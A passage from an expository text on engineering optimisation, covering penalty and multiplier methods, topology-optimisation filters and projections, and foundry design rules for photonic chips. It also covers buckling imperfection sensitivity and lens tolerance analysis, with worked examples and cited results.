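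$$\Delta x = A^{T}(AA^{T})^{-1} d$$

Here A and d cover only the targets in use. The program then adds another target and continues. Edge thickness is one more target and needs no weight relative to the blur. Taking the smallest change also keeps the lens close to one the designer has already accepted, but she has to know what value of each quantity is good enough. The order in which she introduces the targets can affect the result, and if two targets always change together, AAᵀ cannot be inverted.

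Multiplier methods, the subject of Arora, Chahande and Paeng (1991), in *Multiplier methods for engineering optimization*, combine a moderate penalty with an estimate of the multiplier. In the edge example, the program minimises

$$(t+1)^2 + \mu(1-t) + w(1-t)^2$$

With w = 9 and μ = 0, it gets 0.8 mm as before. It then adds 2w times the shortfall to μ, which makes μ = 3.6, and solves again to get 0.98 mm. A second update makes μ = 3.96 and gives 0.998 mm. Each round cuts the shortfall by a factor of ten while the weight stays at 9, so the designer gets the accuracy of a very large weight without the bad conditioning.

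### Making grey material poor value

In topology optimisation, the unwanted feature is grey material, cells that are neither solid nor empty. Engineers have two ways of penalising it, and the more common one leaves the objective alone and changes the model of the material. This is the power law that gives a half-dense cell an eighth of the full stiffness, known as SIMP (Simplified Isotropic Material with Penalization). Lazarov and colleagues write it in full as

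$$E = E_{\min} + \rho^{p}(E_0 - E_{\min})$$

where E is the stiffness of the material in a cell of density ρ, E₀ is the stiffness of solid material and E_min is a tiny value that keeps the equations solvable when a cell is empty.

With p = 3, each gram in a half-dense cell adds about a quarter of the stiffness it would add in a solid one. An optimiser with a limited amount of material therefore does better to fill some cells and empty others. Lazarov and colleagues point out that the power law works only in problems that restrict the volume directly or indirectly. Without such a restriction, the optimiser would have no reason to avoid cells that provide little stiffness per gram.

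The power law is a deliberate error in the simulation. Unlike the error that produced checkerboards, it can make the unwanted material look less stiff than it is, so the optimiser avoids that material. The score is misleading during the search, but if the search ends with a design made only of solid and empty cells, the error disappears, because ρᵖ equals ρ when ρ is 0 or 1.

A higher p leaves fewer grey regions in the design but makes the best design harder to find. With p = 1, the stiffest-structure problem has a single best solution, with large grey regions, and an optimiser can find it from any starting point. Raising p removes that guarantee. The power law also has zero slope at zero density for any p above 1, so the calculated benefit of putting material back into an empty cell is zero. For problems where this matters, Lazarov and colleagues mention an alternative formula, RAMP, which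 replaces ρᵖ with ρ/(1 + q(1 − ρ)) and has a positive slope at zero density.

The second approach adds an explicit penalty to the objective:

$$\alpha \int \rho(1-\rho)\, d\Omega$$

The integral runs over the whole design region. The expression ρ(1 − ρ) is zero for solid and empty cells and largest at a density of one half. Engineers often use this penalty for devices that guide waves, where grey material may perform well and the power law can't discourage it.

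Lazarov and colleagues say the main difficulty is choosing α. If α is too small, grey material remains. If it is too large, the penalty outweighs the physics and pushes each cell towards the nearer extreme, so a cell at 0.4 empties and one at 0.6 fills, whether or not the structure needs material there. The right value also depends on the scale of the objective, so it may differ between devices. An engineer can limit the total greyness instead, but must then choose the limit. Lazarov and colleagues also describe a variant that penalises greyness in a local average of the density, which discourages very fine features too, but they find α just as hard to choose there. Some grey usually remains under either approach, which is one reason engineers add filters and projections.

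### Overlap and crowding on a chip

Blocks on a chip must not overlap, but shortening the wires pulls them together. In a simple problem with no fixed connections, the shortest layout puts every block in the same place. Chip designers therefore minimise

$$\text{wirelength} + \lambda \times \text{overlap}$$

where λ is now the weight on overlap. In simulated annealing, the program moves or swaps blocks at random. It keeps every move that lowers this total and some moves that raise it, with a probability that falls as the run goes on. Allowing overlap lets a block pass through its neighbours to a better position. If the program prohibited overlap from the start, many of these routes would be closed.

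Analytical placers move all the blocks at once by following gradients. Comparing every pair among millions of small cells would take too long, so these programs typically divide the chip into a grid and penalise each square that holds more than its share:

$$\lambda \sum_{\text{squares } b} \max(0,\; D_b - D_{\text{target}})^2$$

where D_b is the fraction of square b that the cells cover.

As with the lens edge, a squared penalty leaves part of the violation in place. Suppose two chip blocks of width 1 lie on a line, joined at their centres by n wires of length d. Minimising the total wire length plus the overlap penalty, nd + λ(1 − d)², leaves an overlap of n/(2λ). With λ = 5, one wire leaves an overlap of 0.1 and five wires leave 0.5. With a single weight for the whole chip, the blocks with the most connections therefore overlap the most. Placement programs usually finish with a separate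 step, legalisation, that moves the blocks to permitted positions.

A very large λ from the start would reduce the overlap but give a poor layout. Most cells start in a heap near the middle, and a strong penalty would push each one into the nearest free space before the wire-length term had pulled connected cells together. Programs therefore start with a small λ and raise it.

Kim (2012), in *Multiobjective Placement Optimization for High-performance Nanoscale Integrated Circuits*, measures the trade-off between keeping wirelength short and producing a layout that can be built. His program adds to the wirelength a penalty equal to λ times the distance between the current layout and a legal one. On a large test circuit, the distance falls as λ rises, while the wirelength gradually grows.

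Kim also tested a hard limit by confining 50 cells to a fixed region. The wirelength score improved from 145.39 to 144.57. Adding a constraint can never improve the best possible score, so the unconstrained run must have produced a layout that scored at least 0.6 per cent worse than the best one. A constraint can sometimes help an imperfect search by steering it away from a poor solution.

### Requirements that nobody can measure

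All these methods need a number for how far a design is from meeting the requirement. Edge thickness, greyness and overlap are easy to calculate once someone has thought of them, but many other things designers care about are harder to express as numbers.

In *Adding boundary conditions to the merit function*, a post on the OpticStudio user forum, David (2022) describes wanting a lens of a particular form. He could easily sketch a plausible version, but the optimiser would "lunge about frantically" and often return a good lens of some other kind. His remedy was to put upper and lower bounds on every thickness and curvature, which took a lot of effort. The bounds keep the lens near his sketch, but they don't define the form itself. They would also exclude a lens of the same form with quite different dimensions.

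Another user, Mark Nicholson, replied that this freedom was a good thing, because designers had arrived at many classic forms by tracing only a handful of rays. He had noticed that the optimiser tends to add an element close to the image, where it flattens the field very effectively. Classic photographic lenses don't have one there because the camera's shutter and viewfinder took up that space. For such a camera, a minimum distance behind the lens would state the requirement better than David's many bounds, but the designer has to know why the old lenses looked as they did to write it.

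## Restricting which designs can be expressed

An engineer can choose variables that cannot represent a bad design, rather than relying on a penalty or a limit to mark it down or reject it. *Nanophotonic Inverse Design with SPINS* (2019) gives a simple example from photonics, the design of chips that guide light. The device is a grating, a row of ridges that passes light into or out of the chip. If the variables are the positions of the ridges' edges, the optimiser can place two edges a nanometre apart or even swap them. The engineer can prevent this by using the distances between neighbouring edges as the variables and setting a lower bound on each. Most optimisers can enforce such bounds exactly, and nobody has to choose a penalty weight.

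A description can also exclude a whole class of shapes. Factories usually etch these chips from above, so the pattern has to be the same at every depth in the layer. An engineer who describes the layer with a flat drawing has no variable for depth, so they can't produce a tunnel by accident.

### The three-field method

In topology optimisation, no single variable represents the width of a bar, so a simple bound can't limit it. The usual approach, as Lazarov and colleagues describe it, uses three versions of the density. The optimiser changes a raw density ρ in each cell. The program averages the raw densities over a small neighbourhood to get a filtered density ρ̃, then pushes each filtered value towards solid or empty to get a physical density ρ̄. The simulation uses only the physical density.

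For cells of equal size, the filter is

$$\tilde\rho_i = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\,\rho_j}{\sum_j w_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \max(0,\; R - d_{ij})$$

where d_ij is the distance between the centres of cells i and j, and R is the filter radius. Suppose R is two cell widths. In a single row, each cell then gets a weight of 2 and its two neighbours get 1 each, which amounts to ¼, ½, ¼. Take the alternating row 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. The middle cell becomes ¼ × 1 + ½ × 0 + ¼ × 1 = ½, and so does every other interior cell. Under the power law with p = 3, this material has an eighth of the full stiffness for half the weight.

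The optimiser can still choose alternating raw densities, but the program now simulates them as an even grey, which provides little stiffness for the material it uses, instead of as a checkerboard that seems stiffer than it is. The same happens on a two-dimensional grid with weights of ¼ for the cell itself, ⅛ for each neighbour that shares a side and 1/16 for each that shares a corner.

*Maximum length scale in density based topology optimization* (Lazarov and Wang, 2017) compares the filter to one that removes high notes from sound. The filter preserves slow variations in density and weakens rapid ones. With weights of ¼, ½, ¼, a pattern that repeats every n cells keeps a fraction cos²(π/n) of its amplitude, which is 0 per cent for a checkerboard (n = 2), 50 per cent for n = 4 and about 90 per cent for n = 10.

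The filter also deals with mesh dependence. If the engineer fixes R in millimetres, a finer grid no longer allows ever thinner members. However, the filter blurs every edge. A sharp step in density of 0, 0, 1, 1 becomes 0, ¼, ¾, 1, and a workshop cannot make the partly dense border.

The projection sharpens these borders:

$$\bar\rho = \frac{s(\tilde\rho - \eta) + s(\eta)}{s(1 - \eta) + s(\eta)}, \qquad s(x) = \tanh(\beta x)$$

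Here η is the threshold between empty and solid, and β sets how steep the transition between them is. With η = ½, a filtered density of 0.55 stays at about 0.55 when β = 1 but rises to 0.96 when β = 32. Programs usually start with a small β and raise it in stages, because a steep projection is almost flat away from the threshold and gives the optimiser little gradient there.

The threshold also determines which features have a minimum size. With η at zero, any cell that the filter reaches becomes solid, so no solid part can be smaller than the filter's footprint. For example, filtering turns one raw solid cell in an empty row into 0, ¼, ½, ¼, 0, and projection then makes the three nonzero cells solid. Gaps have no minimum size at this setting. If three empty cells separate two solid ones, filtering gives the gap values of ¼, 0, ¼, and projection leaves a gap one cell wide. Setting η to one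 guarantees a minimum size for gaps but not for solid parts, and an intermediate threshold alone guarantees it for neither.

Nor does projection guarantee a design free of grey. Lazarov and colleagues measure greyness by averaging 4ρ̄(1 − ρ̄), which gives 0 per cent for a clean design and 100 per cent for an even half-density. They tried three standard problems:

| Problem | Filter only | Projection, η = 0 | Projection, η = ½ |
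|---|---|---|---|
| L-shaped bracket | 20.1% | 2.6% | 0.9% |
| Flexible gripper | 31.5% | 12.3% | 2.1% |
| Heat sink | 42.2% | 33.5% | 15.3% |

The projection allows sharp edges but does not penalise grey material. In the heat sink, where grey material is useful, the optimiser can keep it by holding the filtered density close to the threshold.

### Minimum and maximum thickness

To protect solid parts and gaps together, Zhou, Lazarov and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum length scale in topology optimization by geometric constraints*, put constraints on the filtered density. Across a thin bar, the filtered density peaks along the middle, and the peak is higher for a thicker bar. They require every such peak to reach an upper threshold η_e, and the lowest value in every gap to fall to a lower threshold η_d. Trillet, Duysinx and Fernández (2021), in *Note on the minimum length scale and its defining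 parameters*, work out what this means for width. A straight bar whose peak just reaches η_e has a raw width of

$$h = 2R\left(1 - \sqrt{1-\eta_e}\right)$$

With η_e = 0.75, this gives h = R, and projecting at a threshold of ½ leaves the width unchanged. A filter radius of ten cells therefore rules out bars narrower than ten cells, and setting η_d = 0.25 does the same for gaps. These limits can fail near the edge of the design region, where part of the filter's circle has no cells to average, unless the program corrects for this.

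The formula also assumes that raising the threshold from ½ to η_e makes each bar thinner without deleting it. If a bar disappears, its peak was below η_e and it may be narrower than h. The constraints explicitly prevent bars from disappearing. Many engineers instead use the worst-case method, which scores thinned and thickened versions of a design together and usually produces the same minimum widths. Zhou, Lazarov and colleagues found that it did not do so for a waveguide that slows light. The unmodified, thinned and thickened versions performed equally well, but small holes in one were missing from another, so the final drawing had no definite minimum size. Schul, Mason and colleagues also warn in *Inverse design for scalable photonic systems* (2026) that versions with small features may not share a layout.

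Imposing a minimum thickness reduces performance. Zhou, Lazarov and colleagues designed a gripper that closes by bending. Without size control, its jaws moved 3.86 units, but it had tiny hinges at its joints. Two versions with successively larger minimum thicknesses had no such hinges, but their jaws moved 3.73 and 3.62 units, 3 and 6 per cent less. For a structure that conducts heat away, doubling the filter radius from five cells to ten worsened the score by 21 per cent, from 2.37 to 2.86. The smaller radius had allowed much finer structural detail.

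These constraints need no extra simulations, but they are awkward to use. When Zhou, Lazarov and colleagues applied them to the gripper from the start, the search soon became stuck in a poor design, so they waited 75 rounds for a rough layout to form before applying them. They also had to tune how precisely the program located the middle of each bar and how much violation it tolerated. Fernández, Yang and colleagues therefore regard the method as closer to a finishing tool in *Imposing minimum and maximum member size, minimum cavity size, and minimum separation* (2020). *Inverse-Designed Lithium Niobate Wavelength Demultiplexer via Birefringent Effective Index Approximation* (2026) also applies similar constraints late, in the last 100 of 600 rounds. It corrects ridges and gaps separately because they are narrowest at different heights in the layer.

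Some parts must not be too thick either. A thick column may be too heavy to transport to a tall building, and a thick casting can cool unevenly. Lazarov and Wang offer two ways to limit thickness. The first changes the filter so that it subtracts a blurred copy of the raw density from the original, which removes broad solid areas, and then blurs the difference to remove fine detail. This needs no extra constraint but limits thickness only loosely. In its simplest form, it also forces the material to fill exactly half the region, whatever amount the engineer wanted. The second, stricter method shaves a fixed depth off every surface and requires that nothing remains.

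Fernández and colleagues found that a thickness limit can create a new manufacturing problem, because the optimiser breaks up thick members with many small round holes or long thin slits. The holes satisfy the size limits, but in a 3D-printed part they may trap loose powder or leave no room for the tools that remove temporary supports. Raising the minimum hole size would help, but it would also make every inside corner rounder, which could reduce performance. They therefore also required a minimum distance between neighbouring members.

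### Descriptions that follow the manufacturing process

The three fields began as a mathematical device, but Lazarov and colleagues point out that they closely match electron-beam lithography, which writes tiny patterns on chips. The machine exposes each point of a coating for a chosen time, which corresponds to the raw density. The electrons scatter and spread their energy over the surrounding area, as the filter does. A solvent then removes the coating wherever the energy exceeded a threshold (or, with other coatings, wherever it did not), which corresponds to the projection. If the filter and threshold match the machine, the optimiser is choosing exposure times, so it can only produce patterns that the modelled machine can write. The factory can then use those exposure times directly.

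The limits have to come from tests. For *Nanometer-scale photon confinement in topology-optimized dielectric cavities* (2021), the researchers measured the limits of their fabrication process before designing a device to concentrate light at its centre. Solid features needed a radius of at least 10 nanometres (nm), and empty ones at least 22 nm. Further tests showed that they could make a bridge 8 nm wide in one small area. A uniform 10 nm limit would have ruled out that bridge, so they relaxed the limit to a 4 nm radius at the centre only.

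A cast part has to come out of its mould, so it can't have enclosed holes or undercuts. For a simple mould, an engineer could rule these out by describing each column of the part with a single number, the height of the metal in it. Lazarov and colleagues report more general descriptions for casting and milling that use projections.

3D printing allows many more shapes, but each layer needs something underneath it. Engineers can correct overhangs after the optimisation, although Lazarov and colleagues warn that this may destroy the design's optimality. They also cite a method that builds the rule into the projection without adding constraints. A simple rule of this type works upwards from the bottom layer:

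$$\text{printed density} = \min(\text{proposed density},\; \text{highest printed density among the three cells below})$$

A floating bar disappears because the cells below it are empty. An arm that rises at 45 degrees, moving one cell sideways with each layer, survives, but the overhanging part of a flatter arm disappears. The rule also excludes flat ceilings that a workshop could print on temporary supports and clean up later. The projection excludes these ceilings even when they would improve the part enough to justify that work, whereas a penalty on the amount of support would let the optimiser include them.

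### Foundry rules for light-guiding chips

A foundry is a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. For photonic chips, Schul and colleagues list the limits that foundries set on the width of lines, the spaces between them, curvature, and the area of islands and holes. Software checks each design against these limits, and a foundry may refuse one that fails.

Schubert, Cheung and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse design of photonic devices with strict foundry fabrication constraints*, take the idea of a brush literally. Their program paints each design with one brush for solid material and another of the same shape for empty space:

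1. The optimiser supplies a raw field, which the program smooths into a map of how strongly each pixel should be solid or empty.
2. The program rules out any brush stroke that would paint over pixels of the other material.
3. If some pixels can now take only one material, it makes a stroke that covers them. Otherwise it makes the permitted stroke that best fits the map.
4. It repeats this until it has painted every pixel.

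Every finished painting satisfies the width and spacing rules, and the brushes can produce any design made up of their shapes. But a small change in the raw field usually either has no effect on the painting or changes it abruptly, so the painting has no useful slope. The program therefore simulates the painted design but uses the slope of a smooth approximation to decide how to change the raw field.

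Schubert and colleagues criticise the usual approach of optimising freely and then tightening the rules, because a good design that breaks the rules need not be close to a good one that follows them. Performance often drops as the rules tighten and may not recover. Their method produces a design that follows the rules at every step, so an engineer can stop as soon as one is good enough. In a two-dimensional simulation, a bend in a light channel met its target after 28 steps, and the search could still open and close holes after that.

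They also measured how brush size affects the search, using 20 runs for each combination of device, brush shape and brush size. With 60 nm brushes, the runs consistently met their targets. With 130 nm brushes, about half or fewer of the runs met them for a beam splitter and for a device that separates two wavelengths. Some beam splitters still succeeded at 130 nm, so the restriction had made good designs harder to find but had not removed them all.

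The brushes also exclude some shapes that the foundry would accept, because a brush can be wider than the rule requires. With 10 nm pixels, a notched square brush 100 nm wide guarantees compliance only with an 80 nm rule. The method also has no rule for the minimum area of islands and holes. *Photonic topology optimization with semiconductor-foundry design-rule constraints* (Hammond et al., 2021) instead handles area with added constraints, and presents designs of three devices for nine combinations of foundry rules.

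*PhoTOS* (Padhy and Chandrasekhar, 2024) restricts the optimiser further by having it build devices from a library of ready-made shapes, which makes minimum size and separation easier to enforce. A neural network arranges the shapes on a continuous scale so that the optimiser can move gradually from one to another. Lazarov and colleagues note that optimisation with a fixed number of shapes can converge faster, because there are fewer variables, but the resulting designs may perform worse.

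### Penalties, corrections and repairs compared

*Seeded Topology Optimization for Commercial Foundry Integrated Photonics* (Hiesener, Kaylor and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of enforcing foundry rules on a device that routes two patterns of light into separate channels, running each method 100 times. The conventional method combined the slopes of the performance score with those of the rule violations, much as a penalty does, and 13 of its designs passed the rules. The other method corrected the drawing every 10 to 20 ordinary optimisation steps by filling in solid parts that were too thin and clearing gaps that were too narrow, and 87 of its designs passed.

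The ordinary steps still needed constraints, because without them the optimiser could undo each correction and the design would swing back and forth. The best legal designs from both methods performed equally well, so the corrections mainly made success more reliable. The conventional method might have done better if an expert had adjusted its settings during the run, as designers usually do, but Hiesener and colleagues kept them fixed.

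They also made and measured some devices. In one that converts light from one pattern to another, the loss fell from 1.37 to 0.64 decibels, so 86 per cent of the light got through instead of 73 per cent. They had revised the objective as well as making the outline legal, so both changes may have contributed. But the new outline was smoother, and the new device performed slightly better than its simulation, while the old one had lost about 0.4 decibels more than predicted. When the designers of an earlier version of the two-channel device enlarged a hole by hand to satisfy the area rule, they reduced the transmission of one of the two light patterns.

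Software can now make such repairs with less damage. In *OptiClear*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) took seven devices that an optimiser had designed with an 80 nm blur to discourage fine features. The devices still had between 21 and 799 violations of rules that required only 70 nm. Penalties on narrow gaps and tight curves removed every violation from only one device. The slower version of OptiClear, which uses a multiplier method to search for the shape closest to the original that obeys the rules, removed every violation from all seven. For a device that combines light patterns, the two transmission scores fell from 0.943 and 0.948 to 0.918 and 0.919. A version that follows fixed repair rules took about three minutes instead of 15, but the second score fell to 0.885. Overall similarity to the original shape did not reliably predict performance, because a tiny change near the point where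 light enters can affect performance more than a large change elsewhere.

The same experiments show a trade-off between restricting a design early and repairing it later. With a 70 nm blur, the light-combining device started with scores of 0.942 and 0.961, which the careful repair reduced to 0.912 and 0.907. With a 150 nm blur, it started at 0.902 and 0.877, but the repair did not lower its scores. The best repaired device came from a 130 nm blur and scored 0.932 and 0.914, although comparing single designs isn't enough to establish that 130 nm is the best setting. Even the 150 nm blur left 54 violations of the 70 nm rules for the repair to remove.

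## Designing for manufacturing error

A device can pass every foundry rule and still perform worse than intended, because no factory makes anything exactly as drawn. Engineers therefore distinguish nominal performance, which a design would have if made perfectly, from as-built performance, which includes the effects of ordinary manufacturing and assembly errors. Optimisers have traditionally improved nominal performance, and designers have checked as-built performance after settling the layout.

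The problem with this order is that the best nominal design is often among the most fragile. An optimiser that scores only the perfect version accepts any gain, even one that depends on exact dimensions or an exact load. *Distributionally Robust Shape and Topology Optimization* (2025) mentions an extreme case, a fine-scale material structure that is optimal for one load but becomes the worst possible after even an infinitesimal change in that load. A bundle of parallel rods aligned with the load suggests how this can happen, because almost nothing in it resists a push from the side.

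### Buckling and naive optimisation

Structural engineers know the problem best from buckling, the sudden sideways bending of a slender part under compression. In a panel made of a thin skin with ribs on the back, the whole panel can bow, or the skin can ripple between the ribs. For a fixed weight of metal, deeper ribs raise the load at which the panel bows, and a thicker skin raises the load at which the skin ripples. A perfect panel is only as strong as the lower of these two loads, so an optimiser improves the score by moving metal to the weaker part until the loads are equal. Some early designers assumed that the lightest structure would have several kinds of failure occurring at the same load.

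A real panel is most sensitive to imperfections at exactly this point. The teaching slide *interaction of local and general buckling* gives the reason:

1. A real panel is never quite flat, so it starts to bow as soon as it carries any load.
2. Bowing adds to the compression in part of the skin, which ripples early.
3. The rippled skin is less stiff, so the panel bows further.

If the skin could take a much higher load before rippling, the second step would not begin until much later.

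Two kinds of buckling can be dangerous in combination even when neither is dangerous alone. *Mode Interaction in Structures* describes a column analysed by the engineer van der Neut. Its thin plates gain strength after they ripple, and the column as a whole neither gains nor loses strength when it first bows. Yet for some ratios of the two buckling loads, the interaction made the column sensitive to imperfections. Michael Thompson and Giles Hunt later developed a theory of coincident buckling and took up its consequences for optimisation in *A bifurcation theory for the instabilities of optimization and design* (1977). In *Stability and Optimization of Structures*, Ohsaki and Ikeda (2007) repeat an earlier warning about the "danger of naive optimization" and find it ironic that attempts to optimise a structure's performance produce dangerous structures.

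The Dutch engineer Warner Koiter worked out how much strength an imperfection costs in his doctoral thesis of 1945, which, according to iMechanica's *Warner Tjardus Koiter (1914-1997) and his 1945 thesis* (2007), founded the study of what structures do after they buckle. Suppose a symmetrical structure loses strength as it buckles. Let Δ be the size of its initial imperfection and ξ the distance it has moved sideways, both in suitable units. The load P that it carries, compared with the buckling load P₀ of a perfect structure, is roughly

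$$\frac{P}{P_0} = 1 - \frac{\Delta}{\xi} - b\,\xi^2$$

The term Δ/ξ comes from the imperfection and shrinks as the structure moves. The term bξ² is the strength lost through buckling and grows as the structure moves. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at ξ = (Δ/2b)^(1/3), where the load is

$$\frac{P_{\max}}{P_0} = 1 - 3b\left(\frac{\Delta}{2b}\right)^{2/3}$$

With b = 4, an imperfection of 0.001 reduces strength by 3 per cent, one of 0.008 by 12 per cent and one of 0.027 by 27 per cent. A workshop that becomes eight times more accurate therefore recovers only three quarters of the loss. The curve of lost strength against imperfection is vertical at zero, so the smallest errors do the most harm for their size. In structures that weaken when they buckle to one side but not to the other, the exponent is ½ instead of ⅔, so small imperfections reduce strength even more.

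Kouhia, Pajunen and Poutala (2016), in *On optimisation of structures under stability constraints*, apply this "2/3-power law" to a simple column. A naive designer chooses the column's width and material strength so that it would both crush and buckle at exactly the load it has to carry. This leaves no margin, so any loss of strength makes the column too weak. In their simplest equation, a column ten times as long as it is wide loses about 3 per cent of its strength if it leans by 0.1 mm per metre, and about 14 per cent if it leans by 1 mm per metre. For a column twice as slender, the losses are about 5 and 20 per cent.

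Engineers can't fix this just by requiring a higher buckling load. Ferrari and Sigmund (2025), in *Optimization of the initial post-buckling response of trusses and frames*, optimised a column three times as high as it is wide, choosing among 1,504 possible bars. They minimised compliance with a cap on material, first with no buckling requirement and then with each of two minimum values for the predicted buckling load. They then tested each column with a sideways push that they had left out of the optimisation, equal to 0.1 per cent of the main load.

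| Requirement besides stiffness | Compliance | Predicted buckling load | Load reached, as share of prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.5 | 1.1 | 108% |
| Buckling load at least that of the starting lattice | 32.1 | 6.9 | 90% |
| Buckling load at least twice that | 33.4 | 13.9 | 88% |
| Limits on behaviour just after buckling | 37.9 | 25.6 | 108% |

The buckling requirements helped. Even with the push, the column in the third row carried about ten times as much as the one in the first. But it carried 12 per cent less than predicted and collapsed suddenly at the foot. The even starting lattice had no such shortfall, so the optimisation had introduced the weakness. Ferrari and Sigmund removed it by also limiting how the load changes immediately after buckling, which made the column about 20 per cent more compliant than the stiffest design. The shortfall also depends on the model. These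 bars could only stretch and compress, and when Ferrari and Sigmund let them resist bending as well, the columns fell only 1 and 2 per cent short.

Optimised structures are not always more fragile. Ohsaki and Ikeda show an optimised dome that is less sensitive to imperfections than an unoptimised one. Structures can also be fragile without being optimised. Tang, Lin and colleagues (2023) note in *Buckling strength sensitivity for thin-walled tubes with complex imperfections* that thin tubes such as wind-turbine towers can buckle in many ways at nearly the same load, and that small defects make their strength highly variable.

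### Estimating the as-built performance of a lens

In a lens, the fragility comes mainly from large errors that cancel. Perfect focusing would require each surface to bend light in proportion to the angle at which it arrives. Snell's law uses the sine of the angle instead, which is θ − θ³/6 plus smaller terms, so rays that arrive at large angles miss the focus. A later surface can cancel this error with an equal and opposite one, and the merit function measures only the error that remains at the image.

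If one surface of a lens adds 100 µm of blur and another removes 100 µm, the design has no net blur. The same is true if the surfaces add and remove only 10 µm. But a 1 per cent error in either surface's contribution leaves 1 µm of blur in the first lens and 0.1 µm in the second.

In a guide for users of the lens design program OpticStudio, Chris Normanshire compares two single-element lenses. Both are 100 mm wide, have the same focal length and would produce almost no blur if made exactly as designed. Light meets the front surface at steep angles in the first lens and at gentler angles in the second. With the same manufacturing errors, the predicted blur is 185 µm for the first and 50 µm for the second.

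Lens designers use a tolerance analysis to predict how much manufacturing errors will blur the image. The analysis starts from a list of tolerances, the errors permitted in each dimension and material property. A program changes one value by its full tolerance, refocuses the lens as an assembler would, and records how much the blur grows. It then restores that value and tests the next. The result is a sensitivity table, and designers call its largest entries the worst offenders.

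The second step combines the entries. Adding them up would assume that every dimension is wrong by its full tolerance, in the most harmful direction, in the same lens. Independent errors rarely line up like this, so designers usually take the square root of the sum of the squares. Here is an example with two lenses and three possible errors:

| | Lens A | Lens B |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal blur | 2 µm | 4 µm |
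| Blur from each error | 3, 4 and 12 µm | 1, 2 and 2 µm |
| Errors combined | √(9 + 16 + 144) = 13 µm | √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3 µm |
| As-built blur | 2 + 13 = 15 µm | 4 + 3 = 7 µm |

An optimiser that scores nominal blur picks lens A, which is half as blurred on paper and about twice as blurred when built.

Because the errors combine as squares, money is best spent on reducing the largest one. Eliminating the 3 µm error in lens A would reduce the combined error only from 13 to 12.6 µm, while halving the 12 µm error would reduce it to 7.8 µm.

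Root-sum-square addition is an approximation, because two errors together can do more or less harm than their separate effects suggest. The third step, a Monte Carlo analysis, avoids this approximation by simulating a production run. In the standard procedure, as described in *Robust optical design and closed-form tolerancing through autodiff-based Hessian spectral analysis* (2026), the program draws a random error for every dimension at once, refocuses, records the blur, and repeats this many times. The designer can then find, for example, the blur that nine in ten lenses will stay below.

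If manufacturing errors would degrade performance too much, the designer can demand tighter tolerances, such as an error of 0.1 per cent in a surface's radius of curvature instead of 0.2 per cent. Normanshire warns that this can significantly increase the cost of the parts. Tighter tolerances also leave the design as sensitive to errors as it was before.

### An evolved lens and an expert's lens

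The camera lens that Thibault and colleagues evolved to a commercial specification is a well-documented case. The expert's lens took about 40 hours, the limit of the client's budget, and only just met the specification. The evolved lens was better on paper by a factor of almost two. Thibault and colleagues then gave both lenses the same tolerances:

- 0.1 mm in the thickness of each element and each air gap
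- 0.1 mm in the sideways position of each element
- 0.05 mm of wedge, the difference in edge thickness from one side of an element to the other
- 0.001 in the refractive index of the glass, and 1.0 in the number that describes how it spreads colours
- four fringes (each half a wavelength of test light) in the curvature of each surface, and one fringe of irregularity

The assembler could refocus by moving the detector within a 5 mm range. Each Monte Carlo analysis simulated 20 lenses, with normally distributed errors.

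| | Expert's lens | Evolved lens |
|---|---|---|
| Worst offender | Sideways position of third element | Thickness of second element |
| Growth in blur from that error alone | 109% | 1,500% |
| Growth in blur, best of 20 | 158% | 225% |
| Growth in blur, average | 300% | 850% |
| Growth in blur, worst of 20 | 500% | 1,900% |
| One lens in ten is below | 13 µm | 15 µm |
| Half are below | 25 µm | 34 µm |
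| Nine in ten are below | 32 µm | 63 µm |

The expert's lens did better at every level. Thibault and colleagues conclude that the evolved lens was up to four times as sensitive, which roughly matches the worst cases, 1,900 against 500 per cent. These percentages exaggerate the practical difference because the evolved lens started with about half the blur. An 850 per cent increase on half the blur gives a lens only about a fifth more blurred than a 300 per cent increase on the full amount. The percentiles in micrometres are a fairer comparison, with a modest gap at the median and a twofold gap among the poorer lenses. The twofold figure is rough because, with 20 trials, the last row depends on the two or three worst lenses of each kind.

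The result did not surprise Thibault and colleagues. Light bent less smoothly through the evolved lens, particularly at its last element, and the last two elements were quite thick. An optical designer can use experience to reject such shapes while designing. Thibault and colleagues write that the shape of a lens is hard to quantify and has more to do with the designer's "personal feeling".

A lens designer's feeling about shape is useful largely because it predicts how well a lens will tolerate manufacturing errors, and a program can calculate that directly. Thibault and colleagues say that the search could easily have taken this into account by including manufacturing tolerances among its criteria, though they did not run such a search. The designer's feeling looks like tacit knowledge of Polanyi's kind, which is hard to write down, but an engineer may not have to capture it if she can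 measure what it predicts. A tolerance score would still miss anything else the designer dislikes about the shape.

### Merit functions that include manufacturing error

Running the tolerance analysis on every candidate is the obvious way to do this, but it is slow. One of Normanshire's examples has 181 separate errors, so even a plain sensitivity table would multiply the work for each candidate by well over a hundred. Lens designers have therefore looked for measures that take less computation.

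OpticStudio penalises steep ray angles because they create the large errors that later surfaces have to cancel. The penalty at each surface grows roughly as the square of the angle, with more weight where the surface refracts strongly, so an angle of 45° adds about nine times the penalty of one of 15°. Normanshire reports no loss of speed, because the merit function already traces these rays.

He tested the penalty on a lens with nine elements, starting from flat plates. A global search ran for three hours with the penalty and three hours without it:

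| | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal blur | 1.65 µm | 3.8 µm |
| As-built blur, root-sum-square | 81.9 µm | 22.9 µm |
| As-built blur, average of 500 simulated lenses | 38.1 µm | 16.0 µm |
| Nine in ten of the 500 are below | 55.8 µm | 23.1 µm |

The second lens is about 2 µm worse on paper but 22 µm better on average when built. This is only one pair of designs, from the company that sells the feature, and a different search might have found a less fragile lens without the penalty. Root-sum-square addition nearly matches the level that nine in ten lenses achieve for the second design, but overstates that level by almost half for the fragile one.

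The ray-angle penalty is a proxy that does not depend on which factory makes the lens. It leads to the same design for a workshop that is poor at centring elements as for one that is poor at controlling thickness. The penalty also needs a weight, which Normanshire set to 10 to increase its effect.

*Robust optical design and closed-form tolerancing* proposes a measure that does include the tolerances. Suppose each dimension i has a random error that averages zero and has a typical size σᵢ. Errors in opposite directions then cancel on average as far as the slope of the blur is concerned, and what remains depends on its curvature Hᵢᵢ, the rate at which the slope itself changes with that dimension. For small independent errors, the average increase in blur is

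$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i H_{ii}\,\sigma_i^2$$

Halving one tolerance cuts its contribution to the blur to a quarter. This holds only while the errors are small enough for a quadratic curve to describe the blur. Modern ray-tracing programs can calculate the curvatures exactly, without simulating a production run.

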